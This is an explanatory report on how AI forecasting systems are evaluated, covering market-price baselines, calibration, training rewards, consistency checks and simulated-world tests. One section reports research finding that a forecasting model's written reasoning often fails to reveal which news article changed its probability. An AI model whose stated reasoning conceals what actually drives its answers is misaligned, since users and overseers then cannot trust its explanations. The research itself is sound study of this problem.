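Dominus calculates what an entrant would earn on market questions by submitting the price unchanged. Someone who copied the price on the due date would match the market on every question, so their index would depend only on the market's average Brier score. On August 11, 2026, that average was 0.0769, which converts to an index of 72.26. But entrants receive a price that is ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score 0.0076 higher on the 3,175 questions that had both prices. Adding this difference to the average lowers the index to 70.93. Of the 273 entries on the tournament leaderboard, 204 scored no better than that on market questions.

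Dominus also compared each of 527 forecasters with the market, using only forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions. The test randomly resampled each forecaster's questions 2,000 times and recalculated its average difference from the market. It found that 442 forecasters did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the 527 tests.

Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price entrants were shown, but the test uses the benchmark's difficulty figures, which come from the price on the due date. The forecasters therefore had to beat the equivalent of 72.26, not 70.93. Fewer of them would have lost significantly against the older price, and one or two might have won. The due-date price is still a fair comparison for systems with web access, since they can look it up before submitting. The 527 also seem to include many of FRI's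 own runs of older bare models, so 442 is a poor guide to how many current systems lose to the market.

Only two forecasters beat the due-date price before the correction:

| | Lead over the market (Brier score) | 95% range | p-value | Index on market questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's May 2026 system | 0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 | 0.004 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 | 0.017 | 75.6 |

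Dominus argues that these two results don't need the correction, because FRI and Good Judgment had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi, because FRI singled out its system for being at the top of the leaderboard, which uses many of the same results. If luck helped put Cassi there, it also helped Cassi in the test. The difference between the two leads is also much smaller than either margin of error, so the table can't show whether Cassi or the superforecasters are better.

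The two leads come from different questions, so the adjustment is fair only if a forecaster's lead over the market doesn't depend on how hard the questions are. Dominus found that it does depend on difficulty: forecasters do best relative to the market when the price is near 50%, and worst when it is near 0% or 100%. The gap between these extremes is 0.035 for the average forecaster, twice the superforecasters' lead, but only 0.013 for the strongest forecasters. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions raises their lead only from 0.0173 to 0.0179, so this dependence on difficulty makes little difference here, though it could distort other comparisons.

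### How much the price helps

FRI runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Dominus compared 2,916 of these pairs from 30 runs. The models' median index on market questions was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. They improved in 29 of the 30 runs, but would still have done better on average by submitting the price unchanged.

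A bare model's score with market prices is almost useless for predicting how it would do on a question that no market covers. Systems that search for news should lose less accuracy without the price, but nobody can measure how much less because outside teams don't submit matched runs with and without it.

Some of the leading outside systems make forecasts close to market prices. One anonymous entry among the top 30 had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price, and another had 58%. This doesn't prove that they copied the market, because about half the market questions have a price below 5% or above 95%, where any competent forecaster will often be close to the price.

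Cassi has described how an earlier version of its system used the market price. According to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, the system searched for news and combined several models' forecasts before considering the price. If the combined forecast differed greatly from the price, a language model reviewed the forecast and could change it. This step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. The system's accuracy on market questions therefore came partly from the market price, but a system that only copied the price would be no more accurate than the market.

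The superforecasters were also given the market price with their questions, and some of their written explanations refer to it. One thought that a price of 36% was "about right". Using the price is sensible for a person or a machine, and it doesn't make the comparison between Cassi and the superforecasters less fair. But neither score shows how well they would forecast without a market price.

### Why the superforecasters' index fell

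In April 2026 the superforecasters had an index of 80.3 on market questions, well ahead of the best AI system's 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, even though their forecasts hadn't changed and their lead over the market was still 0.0173.

The fall came from the last step of the adjustment, which adds the market's average Brier score across all questions. As harder questions resolved, that average rose by 37%, from about 0.056 to 0.077, which lowered every forecaster's index. Copying the due-date price would have scored 76.31 in April and 72.26 in August.

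Comparing the April and August figures could easily make it look as if the superforecasters had got worse. Percentages based on the index are just as unstable. Good Judgment calculated in April that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With the August average and the same leads over the market, the AI system's error would have been about a third larger than theirs.

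This rescaling did not cause the rise of AI on market questions, because on any given day the benchmark adds the same number to everyone's score. In April the best AI system scored slightly below what copying the due-date price would have scored, and in August Cassi's system scored more than four points above it. Dominus recommends that FRI publish the score for copying next to the rankings, so that readers can see each forecaster's lead over the market.

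### Information beyond the price

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still provide information that the market price doesn't reflect. Suppose a model makes every forecast too extreme but uses court rulings that traders miss. Its Brier score may be poor, yet someone who combined its forecasts with the price would forecast more accurately than someone who used the price alone.

In the preprint *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) tried to measure this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Vaticinus develops its own forecasting systems, so it may benefit from a finding that ordinary models add little. For each model, it fitted one formula that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that also uses the model's forecast. It then measured how much the second formula improved the average log score over the first.

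An extra input always improves the fit a little by chance. With N questions, a useless forecast is expected to improve it by 1/(2N). That is 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.018 for 28, which is about how many each superforecaster answered. The preprint subtracts this amount from every result. Without the correction, small recent rounds would have made new models look better than old ones.

After the correction, the bare models improved the log score by about 0.001. If the market gave 60% to what happened, that would raise it to 60.06%. The superforecasters improved the score by 0.09 on average, enough to raise 60% to about 66%. Newer models did no better than older ones. Showing models the price made their forecasts more accurate but hardly changed how much they added to the price's accuracy. On the same 56 questions, the superforecasters' advantage over the models was 0.087, with a 95% range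 from 0.004 to 0.177.

That range is very wide. The human figure comes from 23 people in one round, and the preprint presents it as a check that the measure can detect added information, not as an estimate of how much better people are. The superforecasters may also have contributed partly by correcting known biases in market prices, such as a tendency to overrate long shots, and a simple formula could do that too.

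Fresher information may also explain part of the gap. The preprint gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on the superforecasters' 56 questions, whereas Dominus gives 0.100 on almost the same set, using the price on the due date. The scores probably differ because the preprint uses the older price. If so, the superforecasters had access to up to ten days of later news and prices, while most of the bare models couldn't search for any. A person who simply copied the new price would then appear to add information.

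The preprint's main result is about models on their own, while the parity claim rests on systems like Cassi's that search for news and combine several forecasts. Systems from outside teams improved more on the market price, by about 0.004, but the average improvement is almost zero without their best round. Dominus' results for Cassi are more favourable, but they concern one system that had already ranked first. A new round could have superforecasters and AI systems answer the same questions, with and without the market price. This would measure both how much they improve on the price and how well they forecast without it.

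## Whether AI forecasters' stated probabilities match outcomes

A forecaster can match the superforecasters' Brier score even if a quarter of the events to which it gives a 90% probability don't happen. This matters little to someone choosing between two systems, but a great deal to someone who has to act on a single 90% forecast. Direct measurements of calibration have found errors in both directions. Language models on their own are usually overconfident, while some full forecasting systems give probabilities too close to 50%.

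### KalshiBench

In December 2025 Nel published KalshiBench, a calibration test built from questions on Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. Five models received 300 questions that resolved after October 1, 2025, with the rules for settling them but no news. For each question, a model answered yes or no and stated a probability.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Published calibration error | Wrong when over 90% confident |
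|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.120 | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 0.284 | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 0.298 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 0.395 | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 0.297 | 32.4% |

The published calibration errors are probably much too high for every model except Claude. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 answered "yes" only 69 times and gave a figure below 50% only once. It seems to have stated its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so the test counted a confident "no" as a confident "yes". DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen show the same pattern less strongly.

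Comparing average confidence with accuracy largely avoids this mix-up. All five models were overconfident by this measure. The gap was 4.5 points for Claude, 15 for GPT-5.2 and 16 for Qwen. These are minimum estimates of the calibration error, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others. Even so, GPT-5.2 was probably not off by the 40 points that its published error implies.

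The mix-up also affects the comparison with the base rate. About 40% of the events happened, so always forecasting 40% would have scored 0.241. Nel reports that only Claude did better, with 0.227, and that GPT-5.2 scored 0.433. If each forecast was really the model's confidence in its preferred answer, Nel's averages imply a score of about 0.25 for GPT-5.2 and 0.22 for DeepSeek. GPT-5.2 would then be roughly level with the base rate, and DeepSeek slightly better than Claude.

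Nel also concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, on the grounds that GPT-5.2 reasoned at far greater length than Claude. That conclusion is based on the inflated figure and on a comparison of models from different companies. More reasoning improved the score in all eight of Metaculus' pairs of bots.

The results at high confidence are more reliable. A well-calibrated model would be wrong less than 10% of the time when it is over 90% confident, but these models were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. DeepSeek's 15% comes from fewer than 50 answers and might be bad luck, but the rates for Kimi, GPT-5.2 and Qwen are too high to be explained by bad luck.

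### Newer models and full systems

Newer models have also been overconfident in tests, although these used rather specialised questions. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions about scientific results, but that every model was overconfident on yes-or-no questions and predictions of dates. GPT-5.4 got only about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so an average confidence much above 50% would have been too high.

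In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. The estimates were still useful for choosing which conjectures to try, since the model solved three of the eight it rated at 80–89% and only two of the 42 it rated at 50–59%. None of the estimates was below 50%. If the researchers kept only conjectures that the model considered promising, that selection would have favored overestimates, which would explain part of the gap between its estimates and its results.

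Full forecasting systems have often been underconfident. Alur and colleagues found that their models hedged, for instance giving 60% to events that should have been given about 85%. In one case the model estimated that a swimming record that had stood for 14 years had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for surprises. The question covered the Paris Olympics, so some caution was reasonable. Murphy found overconfidence on questions from Polymarket and underconfidence on those from DBnomics, a collection of public statistics.

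One reason for the difference is that full systems average several runs. Suppose two runs start at 50%, find independent evidence, and each arrive at 70%. The combined evidence supports a forecast of about 84%, but the average is still 70%. The KalshiBench models answered alone, so no averaging moderated their confidence.

### Rewards that separate errors from guesses

Nel suggests that human feedback during training makes models overconfident, because people may prefer answers that sound sure. Alur and colleagues suggest that the same kind of feedback makes models hedge, but neither they nor Nel tested these explanations.

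The effect of the training reward is easier to demonstrate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, and the developer adjusts it to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. Reasoning models usually get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence they state. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence therefore gets the same reward as a wrong answer offered as a guess.

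Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, compared this reward with two alternatives. Their questions have no fixed list of answers. One asks who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by July 17, 2025. The model names someone and states its confidence q that the name is right. A reward based on the Brier score then gives

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right
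- −q² if the answer is wrong

Their preferred reward adds this to the usual 1 or 0. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Average right-or-wrong reward | Brier reward if right | Brier reward if wrong | Average Brier reward | Average combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
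| 90% | 0.40 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.09 | 0.31 |

The right-or-wrong reward is the same in every row, so the model gains nothing by stating 40% rather than 90%. Like the Brier score, the average Brier reward is best when the stated confidence equals the true chance p, and its value is then p².

The Brier reward alone gives a model little reason to guess on hard questions. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, stated with 5% confidence, earns an average of 0.0025, hardly more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. A model trained this way answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. With the combined reward, the same guess earns an average of 0.0525, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The combined reward also produced more right answers than the Brier reward alone, with equally good Brier results. Rewarding only correctness left the average Brier reward below zero, so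 the model would have scored better on that measure by always stating zero confidence.

Chandak and colleagues used the combined reward to train OpenForecaster, a small model based on Qwen3-8B, on about 52,000 questions written from news articles. Its calibration also improved on general knowledge and science tests unrelated to forecasting.

This kind of training doesn't guarantee good calibration on new types of question. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, tested OpenForecaster on later questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Its calibration error was 0.084, compared with 0.164 for the model it was built from. The improvement was much smaller on questions from Kalshi, from 0.116 to 0.093. They also tested Future-as-a-label, a larger model that another team had trained with the log score. Training had cut its calibration error from 0.111 to 0.046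 on Metaculus and Polymarket but raised it from 0.097 to 0.159 on Kalshi. Both models' rewards encourage honest probabilities only on the kinds of question used in training.

### Correcting probabilities afterwards

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and adjust its probabilities. Alur and colleagues convert each probability p into

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a is √3, or about 1.73. This leaves 50% unchanged and moves 60% to 67%, 80% to 92% and 95% to 99.4%. They took the value √3 from earlier research on combining forecasts by Neyman and Roughgarden, so that they would not be fitting it to their own test. This is the correction behind their ForecastBench score of 0.1076, compared with 0.1140 for the plain average. Most of the gain came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%, which had the most room to move.

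The best value for correcting the superforecasters' median forecasts on the same questions would have been 1.72, almost exactly √3. The superforecasters had not been trained with the feedback that supposedly makes models hedge, so the correction may have worked mainly because combining forecasts pulls them towards the middle, or because the outcomes in this round happened to favour bold forecasts.

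*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same correction to a different forecaster, built on GPT-5.1 with web search, and its Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542 on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. The model and the questions were both new, and the forecasts came from single runs, so there was no averaging to correct for. If events given an 80% chance do happen 80% of the time, raising those forecasts to 92% worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.014. Murphy found no clear overall gain from recalibrating a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although an older test with Kimi K2.5 had shown a small one.

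A developer with a record of resolved questions can fit the correction to that record instead of choosing a fixed value. Platt scaling, which Metaculus tried on bots' forecasts, does this with a smooth curve that can also shift every forecast towards Yes or No. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps, so it can follow more irregular errors but also picks up more noise. When Alur and colleagues fitted both methods to an older set of questions and applied them to ForecastBench, Platt scaling scored 0.1104, gaining little more than half as much as the fixed value did. Isotonic regression scored 0.1134, hardly better than no correction. Metaculus' synthesis, *AI forecasting in 2026*, reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by only 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, about a third of the gain on yes-or-no questions.

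Dai and colleagues ran a larger test of how changing the source of the questions affects corrections. They fitted corrections to Metaculus and Polymarket questions and tested them on 1,614 later questions from the same two sites. For Claude Sonnet 4, Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.104 to 0.034 and the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. They then applied corrections fitted to questions from those two sites to Qwen3-32B's forecasts on 3,208 Kalshi questions. Platt scaling raised Qwen3-32B's calibration error from 0.097 to 0.148, and isotonic regression raised it to 0.141.

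A likely cause is that a fitted correction also reflects how often events happened on the site it was fitted on. If events forecast at 40% happened only 20% of the time on that site, the correction lowers every 40% forecast to 20%. On a new site where such events happen 40% of the time, the original forecasts were right and the correction makes them 20 points too low.

### The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator

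Dai and colleagues developed the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, a small language model that uses the text of a question to correct another model's probability forecast. Unlike Platt scaling, it can therefore correct the same initial forecast differently for different questions.

The calibrator returns a range of plausible probabilities instead of a single number. It describes this range with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The corrected forecast is the average, α/(α + β). With α = 3 and β = 2 the average is 60% and the typical spread is 20 points either way. With α = 30 and β = 20 the average is still 60%, but the spread is only 7 points. (The full version mixes five such curves, so that it can represent cases where opinion is divided.)

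The calibrator can't learn which spread to report from outcomes alone, because the event has the same 60% chance under both curves. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained it to match human forecasts. On Metaculus they used the spread of users' probabilities. Polymarket doesn't provide individual forecasts, so they used the range of prices while the market was open. This is a rough substitute, because a price can move a lot when news arrives even if traders agree at every moment.

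With Claude Sonnet 4, the calibrator reached a Brier score of 0.125 and a calibration error of 0.027, both a little better than Platt scaling. Its main advantage was on Kalshi questions, where it cut Qwen3-32B's calibration error from 0.097 to 0.059 while the other methods increased it. The Kalshi questions had passed similar filters for topic and trading volume, so this result doesn't show that the calibrator would work on a completely new subject. The initial forecasts came from prompting models directly, so a system that already averages several well-researched runs might gain less.

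Forecasts with a wider reported spread had larger errors on average, but the models' stated confidence predicted error poorly. The link between spread and error may be partly because a beta distribution can have a wide spread only if its average is well away from 0% and 100%, and forecasts in that range have higher expected Brier scores anyway. The spread would be more useful if it also identified which of two 60% forecasts was less reliable.

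### What internal activity adds to the stated probability

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) examined whether a model's internal activity is a better guide to whether its answer will turn out right than the probability it states. The researchers, from the interpretability company Goodfire and the forecasting company Eternis, mainly studied Eternis' own small forecasting model. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside the model as it works to estimate the chance that its answer will turn out right.

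On 302 questions with ten answers each, the model's stated confidence was fairly accurate below 50% but too high above it. Answers given about 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those given 75% were right 44%. The probe was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence, but it was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one got the higher score about 76% of the time with either method.

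For this model, then, ordinary recalibration of the stated confidence might have worked as well as the probe, but the forecasting results compare the probe only with uncorrected confidence. In a separate test on mathematics problems, using a model already trained for calibration, recalibrated confidence had a slightly lower error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The evidence for hidden information is stronger for another model, GLM-4.5-Air. Its probe rated the right answer higher 78% of the time, against 69% for the stated confidence, and recalibration with a single curve can't close that kind of gap.

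Probes also do worse on unfamiliar questions. On questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, the probe's calibration error rose to 0.140, though the error of the model's stated confidence was higher, at 0.178. Probes require access to the model's internals, which customers of most commercial forecasters don't have.

The researchers then tested whether the model's written reasoning reveals which evidence affected its forecast. They took 354 questions that came with news articles, removed one article at a time and ran the model again. In 460 cases, removing an article changed the stated probability by more than five points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between two runs on the same prompt, so someone comparing the explanations couldn't have told that the missing article mattered. Yet the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast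 in 78.5% of those cases.

The 23% figure is rough because each probability is an average of only three runs, so some of the five-point changes may be chance, and because the test measured changes in wording rather than meaning. The model was also much more likely to acknowledge evidence that the researchers added. When they inserted a misleading article, the model usually followed it and cited it. It followed the article without mentioning it on only 2.5% of questions.

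In a further experiment, a larger model from the same family had to answer without reasoning. On 67% of the questions, its answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning, and its stated confidence was nearly the same. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. Much of the written reasoning therefore seems to support an answer the model would have given anyway. This may not hold for systems that search as they reason, since their evidence changes along the way. In Murphy's example about the Gulf of Mexico, opening a single page changed the estimate completely.

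A detailed, sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the probability is right or that the forecast depends on the reasons given. A user can find out how much a forecast depends on a particular article by running the system several times with the article and several times without it, then comparing the average probabilities.

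## Testing forecasts about conditional, distant and unprecedented events

Checking calibration requires resolved questions, usually hundreds, which aren't available for many important forecasts. A question about 2050 resolves too late to help anyone choose a forecaster now. A question about the effects of a new law resolves only if the law passes, and for an unprecedented event there is no record of similar forecasts. Testers can still check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other, and they can build simulated worlds in which the missing outcomes occur.

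### Consistency checks

A football team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage. A forecaster who gives a team a 50% chance of winning the tournament but a 40% chance of getting through its group has therefore made a mistake, however the team performs. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses contradictions like this to test systems whose answers nobody can check yet.

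Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and, in a separate conversation, gives a 50% chance that it won't happen. The two should add up to 100%. Taking five points off each lowers the summed squared error however the question resolves:

| | Stated: 0.6 and 0.5 | Corrected: 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

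The correction is certain to improve the pair's combined score by 0.005, but not the score of each forecast. If the event happens, the correction worsens the first forecast's score from 0.16 to 0.2025 and improves the second's from 0.25 to 0.2025. The check proves that at least one of the two forecasts was wrong, but it doesn't show which.

Fluri and colleagues wrote 380 questions in several versions each and counted strong violations by two OpenAI models:

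| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the answer unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Running totals never fall and sports records never get worse | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A if B) × P(B) = P(B if A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test. GPT-4's poor result on Bayes' rule is partly due to a stricter threshold. In the negation test, a violation counted as strong if the probabilities given for an event and its negation added up to more than 20 points above or below 100%. For Bayes' rule, the researchers took the square root of the gap before applying the threshold, so a gap of just over four points was enough.

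Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and rewording checks perfectly. A forecaster with a coherent but mistaken view of the world passes them too. For example, it might give a candidate a 20% chance of winning and an 80% chance of losing, with matching odds for everything that depends on the result, and the candidate might then win easily.

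Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, examined whether inconsistency predicts inaccuracy. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. In the example above, a trader could sell the forecaster a $1 bet on the event for 60 cents and a $1 bet against it for 50 cents. The trader would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happened, for a profit of 10 cents. The paper's formula penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. Forecasts of 89% and 1% for an event and its negation add up to 90%, which is also ten points from 100%, but they count as more than five times as inconsistent as 60% and 50%.

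The researchers ran ten consistency checks on forecasters built from eight models, then compared the results with Brier scores on questions resolved in mid-2024. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
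| An event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than a general knowledge test did, so much of the link may be that better models do better at everything. The check in the first row stands out on both sets of questions. With ten checks and few forecasters, luck probably makes the best one look better than it is, but there is also reason to expect this check to be informative, because it catches anyone who always answers 50% (0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5).

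Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted its answers to make them consistent. The program became more consistent on the checks used to build it, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question. Strong violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those of the rewording check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. If a developer trains a system on particular checks, those checks may therefore no longer work as a test.

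Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks for long-range forecasts, built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Anyone can use them now to test which of two forecasters contradicts itself more often, but not which is more accurate.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a recession if the Democrats win the next election. Testers can score it only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, testers need to ask about 3,500 questions for a comparison that requires 350 scored forecasts.

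People who ask about a recession after a Democratic win often want to know whether the win would cause one. Alexander points out that these are different questions, because voters may choose the Democrats when the economy is already in trouble, and the trouble may continue whoever wins. An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being weak on election day and the winner has no effect on it:

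| Economy on election day | Chance that the Democrats win | Chance of a recession next year, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 60% |
| Strong | 40% | 10% |

Two-thirds of Democratic wins then happen in a weak economy, so the chance of a recession is 43% if they win and 22.5% if they lose. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a voter who took them as advice would wrongly blame the Democrats for the roughly 20-point difference. If a coin toss decided the election, the chance of a recession would be 35% under either party.

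A forecaster can get from one answer to the other by forecasting each combination of economy and winner separately, then weighting weak and strong economies the same way under both parties. Alexander relays a suggestion from people at FRI that AI could do this with many background factors at once. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which would be far too much work for a person but would take a model little compute. The method still gives the wrong answer if the forecaster leaves out something that affects both the vote and the economy. At least one company already does something like this, but according to Alexander nobody has studied how well it works.

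AI models have done poorly on conditional questions even apart from the causal difficulty. Alexander reports that FRI tested models in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. This account is second-hand and gives no figures, and the models are now a year old. The people Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions, but they expected gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

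### Worlds that testers can replay

Researchers can rerun a computer game from a saved point to see what a single change does, which they can't do with an election. FRI uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on *Civilization*, in which computer-controlled civilizations found cities, make treaties and fight wars. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) described the first version of the test in June. A program plays the game to turn 60 and writes a report on every civilization, and models answer questions about later turns. To test a causal forecast, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and let the game continue. Models answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, so their errors about later turns don't come from misreading the report.

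In that version, each question had only one outcome. Five months later, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in a longer paper also called *ForecastBench-Sim*, replayed each saved state 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event happens in 640 replays, its true chance is about 64%, and a forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.0036. With a single outcome, the same forecast's squared error would be 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't. Replays remove most of the luck that makes real contests slow to identify good forecasters.

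The researchers tested 24 models on Freeciv, on an epidemic simulator and on an open version of the city-building game SimCity. To test forecasts of rare events, they asked 940 questions about events in the city game with a true chance of 5% or less. Every model overestimated their likelihood. The true chance averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. The more capable models were generally closer to the true figure.

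Some of this overestimation was unavoidable. The researchers had picked these questions because the events were rare, and a forecaster who can't tell which of several similar events are the rarest will overestimate the probability of those and underestimate the others. The number of questions in a prompt also affected the error. In a trial with eight models, the error was more than twice as large when a prompt contained one question as when it contained 50. GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 65%, the example probability in the instructions, to a quarter of the questions it received one at a time.

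In the test of conditional forecasting, the models answered questions about Freeciv, learned one fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilization would lose three cities, and answered again. When the fact mattered, they usually moved their forecasts in the right direction. But they misjudged how far, and on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. None of the models beat a baseline that ignored the fact and used frequencies from other games. This seems to support FRI's earlier finding. However, no model beat the base rate on the main set of ordinary Freeciv questions either, so the difficulty may be the game rather than conditional reasoning.

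The models did better at forecasting the effect of an intervention. They read a report on an epidemic in a simulated region of 5,000 people and forecast new infections if a quarter, half or 90% of the population got a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. However, the prompt stated how much protection the vaccine gave, and the equations for such epidemics are in textbooks. When the models forecast the epidemic without a vaccine, only seven of the 24 beat a standard formula applied to the numbers in the report. Forecasting the effect of a tax cut is harder, because the prompt cannot state how the economy will respond.

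Alexander argues that although games are easier to forecast than the world, the differences in difficulty between ordinary, conditional and causal questions may be similar in both. This is plausible but untested. Models' overall rankings in the simulations correlated strongly with their rankings on FutureEval (0.90) but only weakly with those on ForecastBench (0.37). Neither correlation was statistically significant once Lee and colleagues accounted for the models' general ability.

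### Whether more capable models make worse long-range forecasts

In May 2026 the same FRI team had published a more worrying result from Freeciv in *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026). They asked 28 models for five percentiles of quantities such as a civilization's treasury or territory. They graded the answers with the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect applies the Brier score to every threshold and adds up the results. They compared each model's score with its place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks. More capable models did better on forecasts 30 turns ahead (correlation 0.67) but worse on forecasts 210 turns ahead (correlation −0.42, 95% range −0.72 to −0.02).

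To find the cause, the researchers generated 50 artificial epidemics that grew exponentially until a public health measure reversed the growth, and showed the models only the growth phase. More capable models again did worse (−0.62). When the series grew in a straight line before dropping, more capable models did better (0.61). More capable models probably did worse on the exponential series because they recognized the exponential growth sooner and raised their upper estimates to follow it.

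Suppose a disease causes 1,000 cases a week. A cautious model gives a 90% chance that the figure will be below 5,000 by spring, and a model that extrapolates the growth gives a 90% chance that it will be below 100,000. For this percentile, the penalty is a tenth of the distance if the estimate was too high and nine-tenths if it was too low:

| Weekly cases in spring | Penalty for an estimate of 5,000 | Penalty for an estimate of 100,000 |
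|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 300 | 9,800 |
| 80,000 | 67,500 | 2,000 |

Which model scores better depends on how often the growth continues. The models might score the same on a yes-or-no question about whether cases will exceed 1,000. More capable models did do better on yes-or-no questions about the same Freeciv games (0.45). Most published tests of AI forecasters, including ForecastBench, use only yes-or-no questions and could miss this kind of error.

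Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they gave models the numbers without saying what they were:

| Data | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, three years ahead from the end of 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| Measles in US states from 1928 to 1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

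They chose the first three because growth had ended in a reversal, so these can't be used to estimate how often the problem would arise in practice. The measles data are fairer, since they cover every usable season before the vaccine. But a real forecaster would also know what the numbers measured. When the researchers added one sentence saying that the series showed a communicable disease, the 20-week correlation shrank from −0.50 to −0.08 among the 23 models they could compare. Naming the country and start date for COVID-19 turned the correlation positive, to 0.39, though this may reflect training data about how the pandemic went.

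Naming the subject made no difference to the hyperinflation forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that Brazil's hyperinflation "could also stabilize", but its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

The November results were partly the opposite. On Freeciv questions about quantities, more capable models did better at every horizon, although none beat a simple forecast based on changes in other games. The typical error was also in the opposite direction, with forecasts that were too low. A quantity should exceed its 75th percentile forecast a quarter of the time, but 150 turns ahead it did so 56% of the time. In the measles data that Merrill and colleagues had used, outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time at 20 weeks.

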